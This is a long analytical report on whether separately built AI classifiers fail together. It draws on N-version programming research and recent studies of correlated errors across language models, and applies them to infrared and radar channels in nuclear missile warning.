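Some pairs of programs had failures that were much more strongly correlated than the average, while other pairs never failed together. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on every one of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

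Around half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot to check for 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared faults.

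Proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that some of the attacks misdescribed it. Knight and Leveson had themselves warned that the result might not extend to other applications. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson also counted a failure whenever any of 241 outputs was wrong, and only one of those outputs was the decision to launch, so the counts do not show how often two programs would have launched an interceptor by mistake. The experiment does show that writing programs separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently, even when each program is very reliable.

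### Why separate work still produces joint errors

A year earlier, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had explained mathematically why this should be expected. Their argument uses what is now usually called the *difficulty function*, θ(x). Of all the programs that competent people might write for a task, θ(x) is the proportion that fail on input x. It is close to zero for easy inputs and much higher for inputs that programmers tend to get wrong.

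Choose one program at random. Its overall failure rate p is the average of θ(x) over all inputs, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones:

p = E[θ(x)]

Now choose a second program, written with no contact between the authors. On any one input, the two fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ(x)²] = p² + Var(θ)

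where Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. A variance cannot be negative. Joint failure therefore equals p² only if every input is equally hard, and in all other cases it is more common. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

They illustrated the effect with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 0.6 chance. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Neither coin influences the other, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if their results were independent.

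The effect is much larger when a few inputs are very hard. Suppose, as an invented example, that each program fails half the time on the hardest 0.1 per cent of inputs and 1 time in 2,000 on the rest. Each program then fails on about 1 input in 1,000 overall, and both fail on about 1 in 4,000. That joint failure rate is 250 times the rate for independent programs and corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. Nearly all the joint failures come from the hard inputs.

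In missile warning, x would be an event, such as a patch of sunlit cloud, a falling rocket body or the launch of an unfamiliar missile. For a trained classifier, the hard events would probably include those missing from the training data. Two developers working independently could have the same gap in their data because nobody had recorded such an event.

Adding channels reduces failures less when errors are correlated than when they are independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a majority vote among five programs cut the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five if the programs had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs instead of five. Voting can also make failure more likely on an input that most programs get wrong. If 60 per cent of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three fails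 about 65 per cent of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe all this. The difficulty function shows why, since r depends on which inputs arrive as well as on the programs. Suppose that a crisis made the hard inputs in the example ten times as common, because more countries were moving and testing missiles. Each program would err five or six times as often, but joint errors would become ten times as common. An estimate of r from a quiet year might therefore be a poor guide to its value in a crisis.

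### Deliberately different methods

The two programs in Eckhardt and Lee's model come from the same pool, so both find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two teams to use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

P(both fail) = E[θA(x) × θB(x)] = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

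The covariance in the last term is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In an invented example, method A errs on 18 in 10,000 inputs of one type and 2 in 10,000 of another, while method B does the reverse. The two types are equally common, so each method still errs on one in 1,000 inputs overall. But both err together on 0.36 in a million, about a third of the rate expected if their errors were independent.

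Littlewood extended the argument to hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. Redundant parts tend to fail together when their working conditions vary, because a harsh environment makes all of them more likely to fail. Deliberate differences between the parts can in theory reverse this tendency, but the benefit is less certain in practice. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) says that complete independence "rarely, if ever, occurs in practice", and that the actual dependence in a system is hard to assess.

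Dual phenomenology is a strong example of what Littlewood and Miller had in mind, since a sunlit cloud is hard for an infrared satellite to interpret but easy for a radar. Littlewood and colleagues call this approach functional diversity, and give the example of aircraft instruments that estimate altitude using different physical principles.

Shared AI could weaken the benefit while the sensors stayed as different as before. If developers adapted one foundation model to both channels, or trained two models on the same simulated attacks, the events that were hard for one channel might become hard for the other. The covariance would rise. With p at 1 in 1,000 in every row, the possible outcomes differ by a factor of almost 3,000:

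| Relation between the two channels | Joint errors per million events |
|---|---|
| Opposite strengths, as in the example above | 0.36 |
| Independent | 1 |
| Correlation of 0.01 | 11 |
| The same few hard inputs, correlation of 0.25 | 250 |
| Always err together | 1,000 |

Even two copies of one model might not belong in the last row, because they would receive different data. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight took inputs that had made the radar programs fail and ran the programs again on slightly altered versions. The chance of another failure ranged from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on the fault. A satellite image and a radar track differ far more than those inputs did, which should make the two copies less likely to fail together. How much less likely would depend on whether the flaw lay in how the model handled one sensor's data or in what it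 had learned about attacks in general.

### Can better accuracy make up for correlation?

AI might reduce each channel's errors so much that joint errors become rarer despite the correlation. This argument is easy to test with the formula for two channels.

Suppose that AI cuts p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the old channels were independent, they erred together once in a million. The new channels do better only if

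(0.0001)² + r × 0.0001 × 0.9999 < 0.000001

which requires r to be below about 0.01. Above that value, a tenfold gain in accuracy leaves the system with more joint errors than before.

The threshold depends heavily on the old channels, however, and they may have been correlated already. For the same tenfold gain in accuracy:

| Correlation of the old channels | Highest correlation at which the new ones do better |
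|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | Any value |

In the last row, the old channels erred together so often that two new channels would be a slight improvement even if they always made the same mistakes. Once correlation accounts for most of the joint errors, the joint error rate is close to r × p, so a tenfold gain in accuracy offsets roughly a tenfold rise in correlation. The case against shared AI is therefore strongest where the existing channels are independent. The physics of infrared and radar suggests that they are nearly independent for natural false alarms, but probably not for real launches that resemble an attack.

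Designers may not be able to change p without changing r, although the comparison so far treats the two separately. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing tends to catch faults peculiar to one program and miss those that programs share. If developers eliminated every error on the easy inputs in the earlier example, each program's error rate would halve, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The joint error rate would stay at 1 in 4,000, because joint errors come from the hard inputs, and the correlation would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would think each program was twice as good, but the pair would protect against joint errors almost exactly as well as before.

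Researchers have measured how often separately built AI models make the same mistakes, but a threshold as low as 0.01 would be very hard to verify for the channels themselves. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

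Greater accuracy still helps when joint errors stay the same, because officers hold fewer conferences when single channels raise fewer alarms. Under launch on warning, where a warning from one family of sensors is enough, the error rate of a single channel matters more than any correlation between channels.

### False alarms and misses under different rules

Whether correlation makes things worse depends on the kind of error and on the rule for combining the channels. Let f be each channel's chance of a false alarm and m its chance of a miss. "Joint" means the joint rate from the two-channel formula, with f or m in place of p.

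| | Both channels must report an attack | Either channel is enough |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm by the system | joint f | 2f − joint f |
| Miss by the system | 2m − joint m | joint m |

If a warning requires both channels to agree, the system raises a false alarm only when both channels do, but a single miss prevents confirmation. If either channel is enough, a single false alarm triggers a warning, but an attack goes unreported only when both channels miss it. Higher correlation makes the channels more likely to err together, so it increases false alarms under the first rule and missed attacks under the second. It slightly reduces the other type of error in each case.

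With an invented false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a miss rate of 1 in 100, a correlation of 0.1 has these effects:

| Error by the system, per million cases | Independent | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm, both must agree | 1 | 101 |
| False alarm, either suffices | 1,999 | 1,899 |
| Miss, both must agree | 19,900 | 18,910 |
| Miss, either suffices | 100 | 1,090 |

Correlation makes false alarms about 100 times as common when both channels must agree to raise a warning, and misses about 11 times as common when either channel is enough. The error rates in the other two rows fall by only around 5 per cent.

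A warning system responds to a single sensor at an early stage and looks for agreement between sensors at a later one. At NORAD during the Cold War, one sensor was enough to open a Missile Display Conference, but not normally enough for high confidence. Correlated false alarms would mainly damage the later stage, where officers rely on agreement. Correlated misses would mainly damage the earlier stage, because if the satellites and the radars both failed to recognise a new type of missile, nobody would have a reason to call the conference.

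Misses also differ from false alarms because an enemy can choose the input. Clouds and falling rocket bodies occur independently of which inputs are hard to classify, so an average over all inputs is a reasonable measure of false-alarm risk. An attacker who knew which events were hard to classify could produce one on purpose. In the example with a few very hard inputs, both channels fail together on 1 input in 4,000 on average, but an attacker who used a hard input would defeat both a quarter of the time.

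Correlation reduces how much a second alarm should persuade the officers in a conference. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of evidence is how much more likely it is during an attack than when there is none. With the same invented rates, one alarm is 990 times as likely during an attack as without one. A second alarm multiplies that ratio by another 990 if the channels are independent, but by only about 10 if the correlation is 0.1.

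Suppose that the probability of an attack before any alarm was one in a million. One alarm would raise it to about 0.1 per cent. Two alarms from independent channels would raise it to almost 50 per cent, but two from the correlated channels would raise it to only about 1 per cent. Officers who wrongly believed that their channels were independent would overestimate the chance of an attack about fiftyfold, and their displays would show the same two alarms in either case.

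## Do separately built AI models make the same mistakes?

Separately built AI models often make the same mistakes, and they do so more often than they would if their errors were independent. Most of the evidence comes from language models, because hundreds of them have answered the same exam questions and researchers can compare their answers. In tests from 2026, the correlation between two models' errors was mostly between 0.25 and 0.5, even when the models came from different companies. In the earlier example of two warning channels, a correlation of just 0.01 made joint errors about 11 times as common as with no correlation.

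How far these figures apply to missile warning is much less certain. The tested models erred far more often than a warning channel should, and they all received identical inputs, whereas a satellite and a radar receive different ones.

### Hundreds of models and the same exam questions

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made one of the largest comparisons in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a fixed set of questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

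| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 14,042, with four options |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models chose wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and they gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A buyer who chose these two because they came from different suppliers would have gained almost no diversity.

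The pattern also appeared outside multiple-choice questions. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared those ratings with ones they had made themselves. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to their agreement when the other features are held fixed. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, and the architecture of many models was not public.

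More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the regression controlled for these features. Compared with two models of average accuracy, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate agreed on wrong answers about 5 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more often on HELM. The HELM difference was about six times the difference associated with a shared supplier. These associations do not show that making a model more accurate causes it to share more errors.

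The 42 and 60 per cent figures are of limited use for a warning system whose channels report only "attack" or "no attack", because two channels that are both wrong about an event will always agree. The more important number is how often both are wrong about the same event. Matching wrong answers matter when the channels also report details, such as the type of missile or its target, because matching details would make a false alarm from both channels more convincing.

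### Correcting for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues proposed a correction for this, called *error consistency*, to compare image classifiers with people:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two models "agree" on an input if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models, each 90 per cent accurate, would agree on 82 per cent of inputs, with both right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. If they agreed on 91 per cent instead, k would be 0.5. For two equally accurate models, k equals the correlation r between their errors.

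Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so a model that is 51 per cent sure of an answer counts differently from one that is 99 per cent sure.

Another research team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This supports the result from Kim and colleagues, but the confirmation is only partly independent because both teams used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

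A plausible explanation for the trend is that better training mainly removes the errors peculiar to one model, as testing does for ordinary programs. The errors that remain in accurate models would then tend to be shared.

### Newer models

Studies from 2026 measured the correlation of errors more directly, and some included much newer models:

| Models compared | Task | Mean correlation of errors |
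|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | Relation between two sentences | 0.39 |
| 15 models from nine providers | Mixed exam and maths questions | 0.46 |
| The same 15 models | Harder exam questions | 0.38 |
| Pairs from the same family | True or false claims | 0.36 |
| Pairs from different families | True or false claims | 0.26 |

The first row comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli scored each judgement against the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

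effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

The next two rows come from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026). Using models from different providers lowered the correlation only slightly. On the mixed questions, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On the harder questions, it was 0.40 and 0.38, respectively.

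Chen also gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model based on the correlation between each pair of AI models predicted 2.3 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent, but Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models all fail. The error rates and r determine the joint error rate exactly for two warning channels, but not for a rule that draws on satellites, radars and intelligence.

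The true-or-false test in the last two rows is the closest to a decision between "attack" and "no attack". Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested 15 open models on five datasets in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). They used simple classifiers called probes to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a different type of probe, the correlation fell again, but that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

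Gorbett and colleagues conclude that choosing models from different families does little to prevent joint errors. That conclusion depends on how often the models err. In their tests, about half of the joint errors would have happened even if the models had been independent, and lowering the correlation cannot remove those. For channels that each err once in 1,000 events, almost all joint errors come from the correlation. Lowering it from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce joint errors by more than a quarter, from 361 to 261 per million events. Diversity would therefore help a warning system more than it helped these language models, but joint errors would still be 261 times as common as they would be if the channels were independent.

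### Image classifiers and toy sensors

Classifying a plume or a radar track is closer to recognising an image than to answering an exam question. The most relevant image experiments are older and used networks that were small by today's standards.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, studied whether redundant networks could reduce the enormous amount of testing that self-driving cars need. They trained networks to recognise handwritten characters and everyday objects, and made them increasingly different in random starting values, architecture and training data. Even the most different networks had an error correlation close to 0.60.

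*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) reports more encouraging results. It compared 82 image models with one standard network, mostly using models of about the same accuracy. Models shared the most errors with the standard network when only their random starting values differed. They shared fewer when the training settings differed, then the architecture, then the training method, and the fewest when the models were trained on different large datasets. Combining the standard network, which was right 76.5 per cent of the time, with a very differently trained one that was right 75.5 per cent of the time raised accuracy to 83.4 per cent.

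The two studies probably disagree because they varied the training data in different ways. Gottschalk and colleagues trained on separate sets of images, but the images appear to have come from the same collections. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared datasets that different groups had gathered in different ways. One network trained on such a dataset was better at recognising man-made things, while the standard network was better at recognising natural ones. The training method often changed along with the dataset, so the data may not be the only cause of such differences. Even so, two contractors who trained on different halves of one archive of simulated missile launches would be closer to the setup used by Gottschalk and colleagues, which produced a correlation of 0.60.

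Gottschalk and colleagues also imitated different sensors by giving each network a flat view of a three-dimensional digit from a different direction. This lowered the correlation between the networks' errors more than changing the networks did, but the errors were still not independent. Two views of one digit have far more in common than the heat of a rocket motor and a radar echo, so the errors of real infrared and radar classifiers should be less correlated than those in this experiment.

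Self-driving cars combine sensors that rely on different physics. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a camera blinded by sunlight while the radar still measures range. It warns that this protection can fail when software freezes or delays the data before the car combines them, or when a calibration error misaligns the sensors while each one still appears healthy. These are equipment faults, not errors a model has learned. None of these studies paired an infrared classifier with a radar classifier and counted how often both were wrong at once.

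### Why models might share mistakes

In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models so alike that they make the same decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed this situation in 2021. Bommasani and colleagues in 2022 and Toups and colleagues in 2023 examined the *component-sharing hypothesis*, which holds that models with parts in common are more likely to produce correlated outputs.

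Kim and colleagues illustrated monoculture with a simulated job market in which every firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of these may have been poor candidates. If all the firms had used one model for the same job, 75 per cent would have got none. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than using a single model would have, but many more than independent rankings would have.

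Several causes could produce shared mistakes, and the evidence for each differs.

Two models trained on the same examples have the same gaps, but they do not always make similar errors. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained seven types of image classifier on the same 2,000 pictures. Errors were strongly correlated between similar types, but only weakly correlated between networks designed specifically for images and the other types. The test used 500 pictures and the classifiers were deliberately not very accurate, so it shows only that models trained on the same data can make different errors.

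If an archive labels a kind of forest fire as a missile launch, every model trained on it could repeat the mistake. None of these studies changed the labels alone, so the size of this effect is unknown. Wrong labels can also distort measurements of shared errors. When a test label is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. This would happen more often with accurate models, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

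Models that share pre-trained parts can make almost the same mistakes. Meta built a version of Llama that can process images from a text-only Llama, and on HELM the two gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. Both received the same text, so the comparison does not show whether their errors would still match if one received an image and the other a written description.

Li and colleagues, who work in the insurance industry, adapted each of eight pre-trained image networks to four tasks, including classifying land in satellite pictures. Networks that did badly on one task tended to do badly on the others. This correlation between average error rates shows that adapted models can inherit the general quality of the original, but it does not show that two of them would fail on the same event.

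Goel and colleagues found that the link between models' accuracy and the similarity of their mistakes was stronger in models with extra training to follow instructions. They also found that using a different architecture, Mamba, might not be enough to make errors more diverse.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models produce text by measuring how well their answers to open-ended prompts compress together. On all ten sets of test questions, pairs of models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers, although the relationship was modest. They suspect that models from different companies have become more alike because their data and training are similar, and perhaps because some developers train models on the output of others.

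Separately built models can make the same mistake because an input is hard for any model. A faint plume behind cloud, for example, may contain too little information to classify correctly. Exam questions can also have a wrong option that looks right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. But for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, so very few were too hard for every model.

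### The case that the agreement is not excessive

The most important criticism of these measurements is that models may make the same mistakes because the questions are hard, rather than because the models are connected. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that models can agree "too much" only relative to a baseline, and that the researcher chooses that baseline. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues that this paper criticises.

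Kim and colleagues compared models with a baseline in which every wrong option is equally likely. Goel and colleagues used a baseline that accounts for each model's overall accuracy. Neither baseline accounts for some questions being harder than others, the same effect Eckhardt and Lee described for computer programs.

Suppose that two models, A and B, classify the same 1,000 images. Each misclassifies 5 per cent of the 800 easy images and half of the 200 hard ones, making 140 errors in total. Within each group of images, the two models' errors are independent.

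| Baseline | Joint errors expected | Joint errors observed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy only | About 20 | 52 |
| Accuracy on easy and hard images separately | 52 | 52 |

A researcher using the first baseline would find a correlation of 0.27 between the models' errors and report that the models share mistakes, but the second baseline accounts for all of that correlation.

Jo and colleagues did the same with the real leaderboards. They used *item response theory*, a method from the study of exams, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on both the model and the question:

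P(correct) = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here d is higher for easier questions, a determines how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Allowing for difficulty substantially reduced the apparent excess agreement, which for some pairs of models on HELM changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

But Jo and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it count as hard and the method detects no connection between the models. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the excess correlation almost disappeared. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

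The same thing can happen in the invented example if we add a model C, trained on other data, that errs on 5 per cent of both groups of images. The 200 "hard" images are no harder for C than the others, so A and B's errors on them now look like a shared weakness. A and C err together on 7 images, exactly the number expected if their errors were independent.

Jo and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right for HELM. The results for the Hugging Face models were clearer. Those models fell into two clusters that corresponded more closely to developer than to accuracy or subject, so some of their agreement seems to come from shared origins.

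Kohli avoided this problem by measuring difficulty without the models, using the amount of disagreement among the 100 people who had labelled each pair of sentences. If difficulty for people had been the only link between the models' errors, the correlation would have been about 0.06 instead of 0.39. This is good evidence that hard questions don't fully explain the correlation, at least for that task. However, some questions may be easy for people and hard for every language model, and Kohli's method would count those as a connection between the models.

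Tieman and Markou adjusted for tempting wrong answers by checking how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong option. This makes unusually similar pairs easier to spot. But it also removes agreement that comes from all the models being drawn to the same wrong answer, so the adjusted results are a poor guide to how similar the models are as a group.

Much of this dispute does not matter for a warning system. Models A and B make 52 joint errors whichever baseline a researcher prefers, and an officer who trusted their agreement would be wrong 52 times. Officers cannot allow for an event's difficulty because they do not know whether it is a hard one. The relevant baseline is therefore the product of the two error rates, and by that baseline the errors of A and B are correlated.

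The right remedy still depends on why the models fail. If A and B fail because of a gap in their training data, replacing B with C cuts the joint errors from 52 to 7. If the images contain too little information for any model, only another sensor could help, not a differently trained model.

### From exam questions to plumes and tracks

The language-model results make it hard to assume that two classifiers are independent just because different companies built them. They also show that models from different suppliers can be closely related, and that high accuracy is no evidence of independence. These findings recur across many models and several kinds of task, and there is no obvious reason for them to apply only to text.

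The size of the correlation, 0.39, is not a reliable input for calculations about missile warning, partly because correlations between rare errors can be much lower than correlations between common ones.

The correlation between two models' errors can fall as errors become rarer, even when the underlying relationship between the models stays the same. Suppose that each input has a hidden score for how confusing it is to each model, that the scores follow a bell curve, and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. A model errs when its score passes a threshold. If the threshold is low enough that each model errs half the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.33. If it is high enough that each errs once in 1,000 inputs, the correlation is about 0.05.

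A correlation of 0.05 would still make joint errors about 54 times as common as under independence, and it could be an underestimate. Chen found that a bell-curve model of this kind predicted too few cases in which all the language models failed, though Chen's test covered a large group of models rather than two. If rare errors come mainly from a few inputs that confuse every model, the correlation could stay high however accurate the models become. The exam results don't show whether this would happen in a warning channel.

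The format of the tests also affects the results. When Chen asked the same graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed together on 12.7 per cent of them. They failed together far less often when given options, but a model that does not know the answer can still pick the right option by luck, which hides some joint failures. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one small model. A plume classifier has no answer letters, but it could have a similar bias towards one category.

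Language models and missile-warning classifiers may differ even more in their training data than in the tests. Language models learn from huge collections of text that probably overlap a great deal. Infrared and radar classifiers would learn from separate recordings, which should make their errors less alike. But if both learned about attacks from the same few simulations, that part of their training data could overlap more than the training data of two language models does.

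Finally, every language model in these studies received the same text. An infrared satellite and a radar observe the same event in different ways, and the toy-sensor experiment suggests that using different sensors reduces shared errors more than using different networks does. The language-model results are therefore more relevant to two classifiers that use data from the same satellite than to a pair in which one uses satellite data and the other uses radar data.

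## Where could shared data, models and suppliers enter the warning chain?

Satellites and radars receive different signals, which helps protect against both being wrong at the same time. That protection is weaker if the developers of their classifiers use the same training examples, pre-trained model or contractors. Governments publish very little about these choices, and the best-documented machine-learning project in American missile warning covers only infrared satellites.

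### What is public about AI in missile warning

Most of the automation in missile warning still seems to follow rules written by programmers rather than patterns a model learned from data. Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) says that rule-based software identifies a launch and its path from satellite or radar data, and that people then validate the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 specialists and officials, gives a similar account and adds that the United States is probably also exploring machine learning.

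The machine learning project closest to nuclear warning is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. A false track is a series of infrared detections that looks like a missile in flight but has another cause. Space Force staff follow more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, which implies about five real events a month. The software compares dozens of features of each track, such as its speed and altitude, to judge whether it is real. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, this approach removed 80 per cent of the false ones and none of the real ones.

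The Space Force planned to accept the software by March 2025. In *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, Reim also expected ground stations to start using it that year, but public sources do not confirm that they did.

In a larger change, FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution) is replacing the ground system that handles infrared data. Sodders explains in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that much of the data used to stay in separate systems, but FORGE will process all of it centrally. Space Operations Command announced that a warning squadron in Colorado had accepted FORGE's data processing for operations in September 2025. By early 2027 FORGE is due to support the squadron that keeps the round-the-clock watch, and the Space Force also plans to feed ground radar data into FORGE. Sodders's account of FORGE does not mention machine learning.

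| Project | Status in late 2026 | Machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based detection of launches | In use | No |
| Pathfinder, which combines data from over 300 sensors for NORAD | In use; role in judging a nuclear attack unclear | Yes |
| Central processing of infrared data in FORGE | In use at one squadron, with wider use planned | Not mentioned |
| Radar data in FORGE | Planned | Not mentioned |
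| Software to sort out false infrared tracks | Developed for use in 2025; use unconfirmed | Yes |
| AI in the wider nuclear command network | Stated aim of US Strategic Command | Yes |

Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told Congress in 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes this statement alongside Congress's policy, adopted in the defence act for 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The act lists three safeguards (how weapons function, how forces check that an order is genuine, and the need for a positive human action to carry it out) but does not include the independence of warning sensors.

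Other plans are at an earlier stage. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also invited bids for software that fuses sensor data on missile threats.

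There is much less evidence about Russia and China. Participants in the Federation's workshop discussed China, but they mainly asked whether anything it did should change American thinking. Both countries have obvious reasons to be interested in AI for missile warning, but public sources do not establish that either uses it for that purpose.

### What AI is meant to improve

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the benefits supporters expect. Software could rule out false tracks, compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and find sensors whose readings suggest a malfunction. Faster analysis could also give officers and leaders a clearer picture while they still have time to think.

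The reduction in false tracks is the best-supported benefit. An 80 per cent cut would reduce the monthly total from 6,500 to about 1,300, or from roughly 217 a day to 43. Staff could spend much longer on each remaining track. The evidence that the software keeps every real missile is weaker. If the trial had the same mix of tracks as daily operations, only about 83 of the 100,000 were real missiles, and losing none of 83 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 3.5 per cent. The developers may have included a larger share of real launches, which would make the result more convincing.

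If the software wrongly rejects a track, an operator can correct the error when the track still appears on screen, but has little chance of doing so when it doesn't. Sodders's 2023 article describes a tool that reduces the number of false events presented to operators. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the contractor, told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, that the tool would still show a doubtful track to the operator, who would make the decision.

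Detecting faulty sensors would address only some of the known failures, because the false warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 began in computers and communications equipment. It is also uncertain whether AI would give leaders more time. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that quick AI analyses would push leaders to decide faster, and others pointed out that governments can gain time without AI.

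### Too few examples of an attack

A model can learn to tell a missile from a cloud using the Space Force's thousands of false tracks and its small but steady supply of data from real launches. But the Space Force has no recordings of a large nuclear attack. The workshop's participants judged AI most risky where the stakes are high, real-world data are scarce and human oversight is difficult. They placed early warning among the lower-stakes uses, but they were considering rule-based software. A trained model that had to recognise a mass attack would meet at least their first two conditions for high risk.

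The infrared and radar classifiers could share a mistake even though each contractor trains on its own set of data, because developers would have to use simulated attacks instead of recordings. Intelligence analysts estimate how an enemy missile behaves, including how long its motors burn and how many objects it releases. Programmers turn the same estimate into artificial heat signatures for the infrared classifier and artificial echoes for the radar classifier.

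The two sets contain different signals, but both describe the same simulated missile. If the analysts make its burn 20 seconds too short, the heat fades too early in one set and the missile flies too slowly in the other. A good simulator makes this worse in one respect, because it keeps heat and motion consistent and so makes the two errors match.

Updates could have the same effect. Stengel said that when a country modifies a weapon or builds a new one, developers have to add it to the training scenarios. If both contractors wait for the same intelligence report, both classifiers are out of date during the same months.

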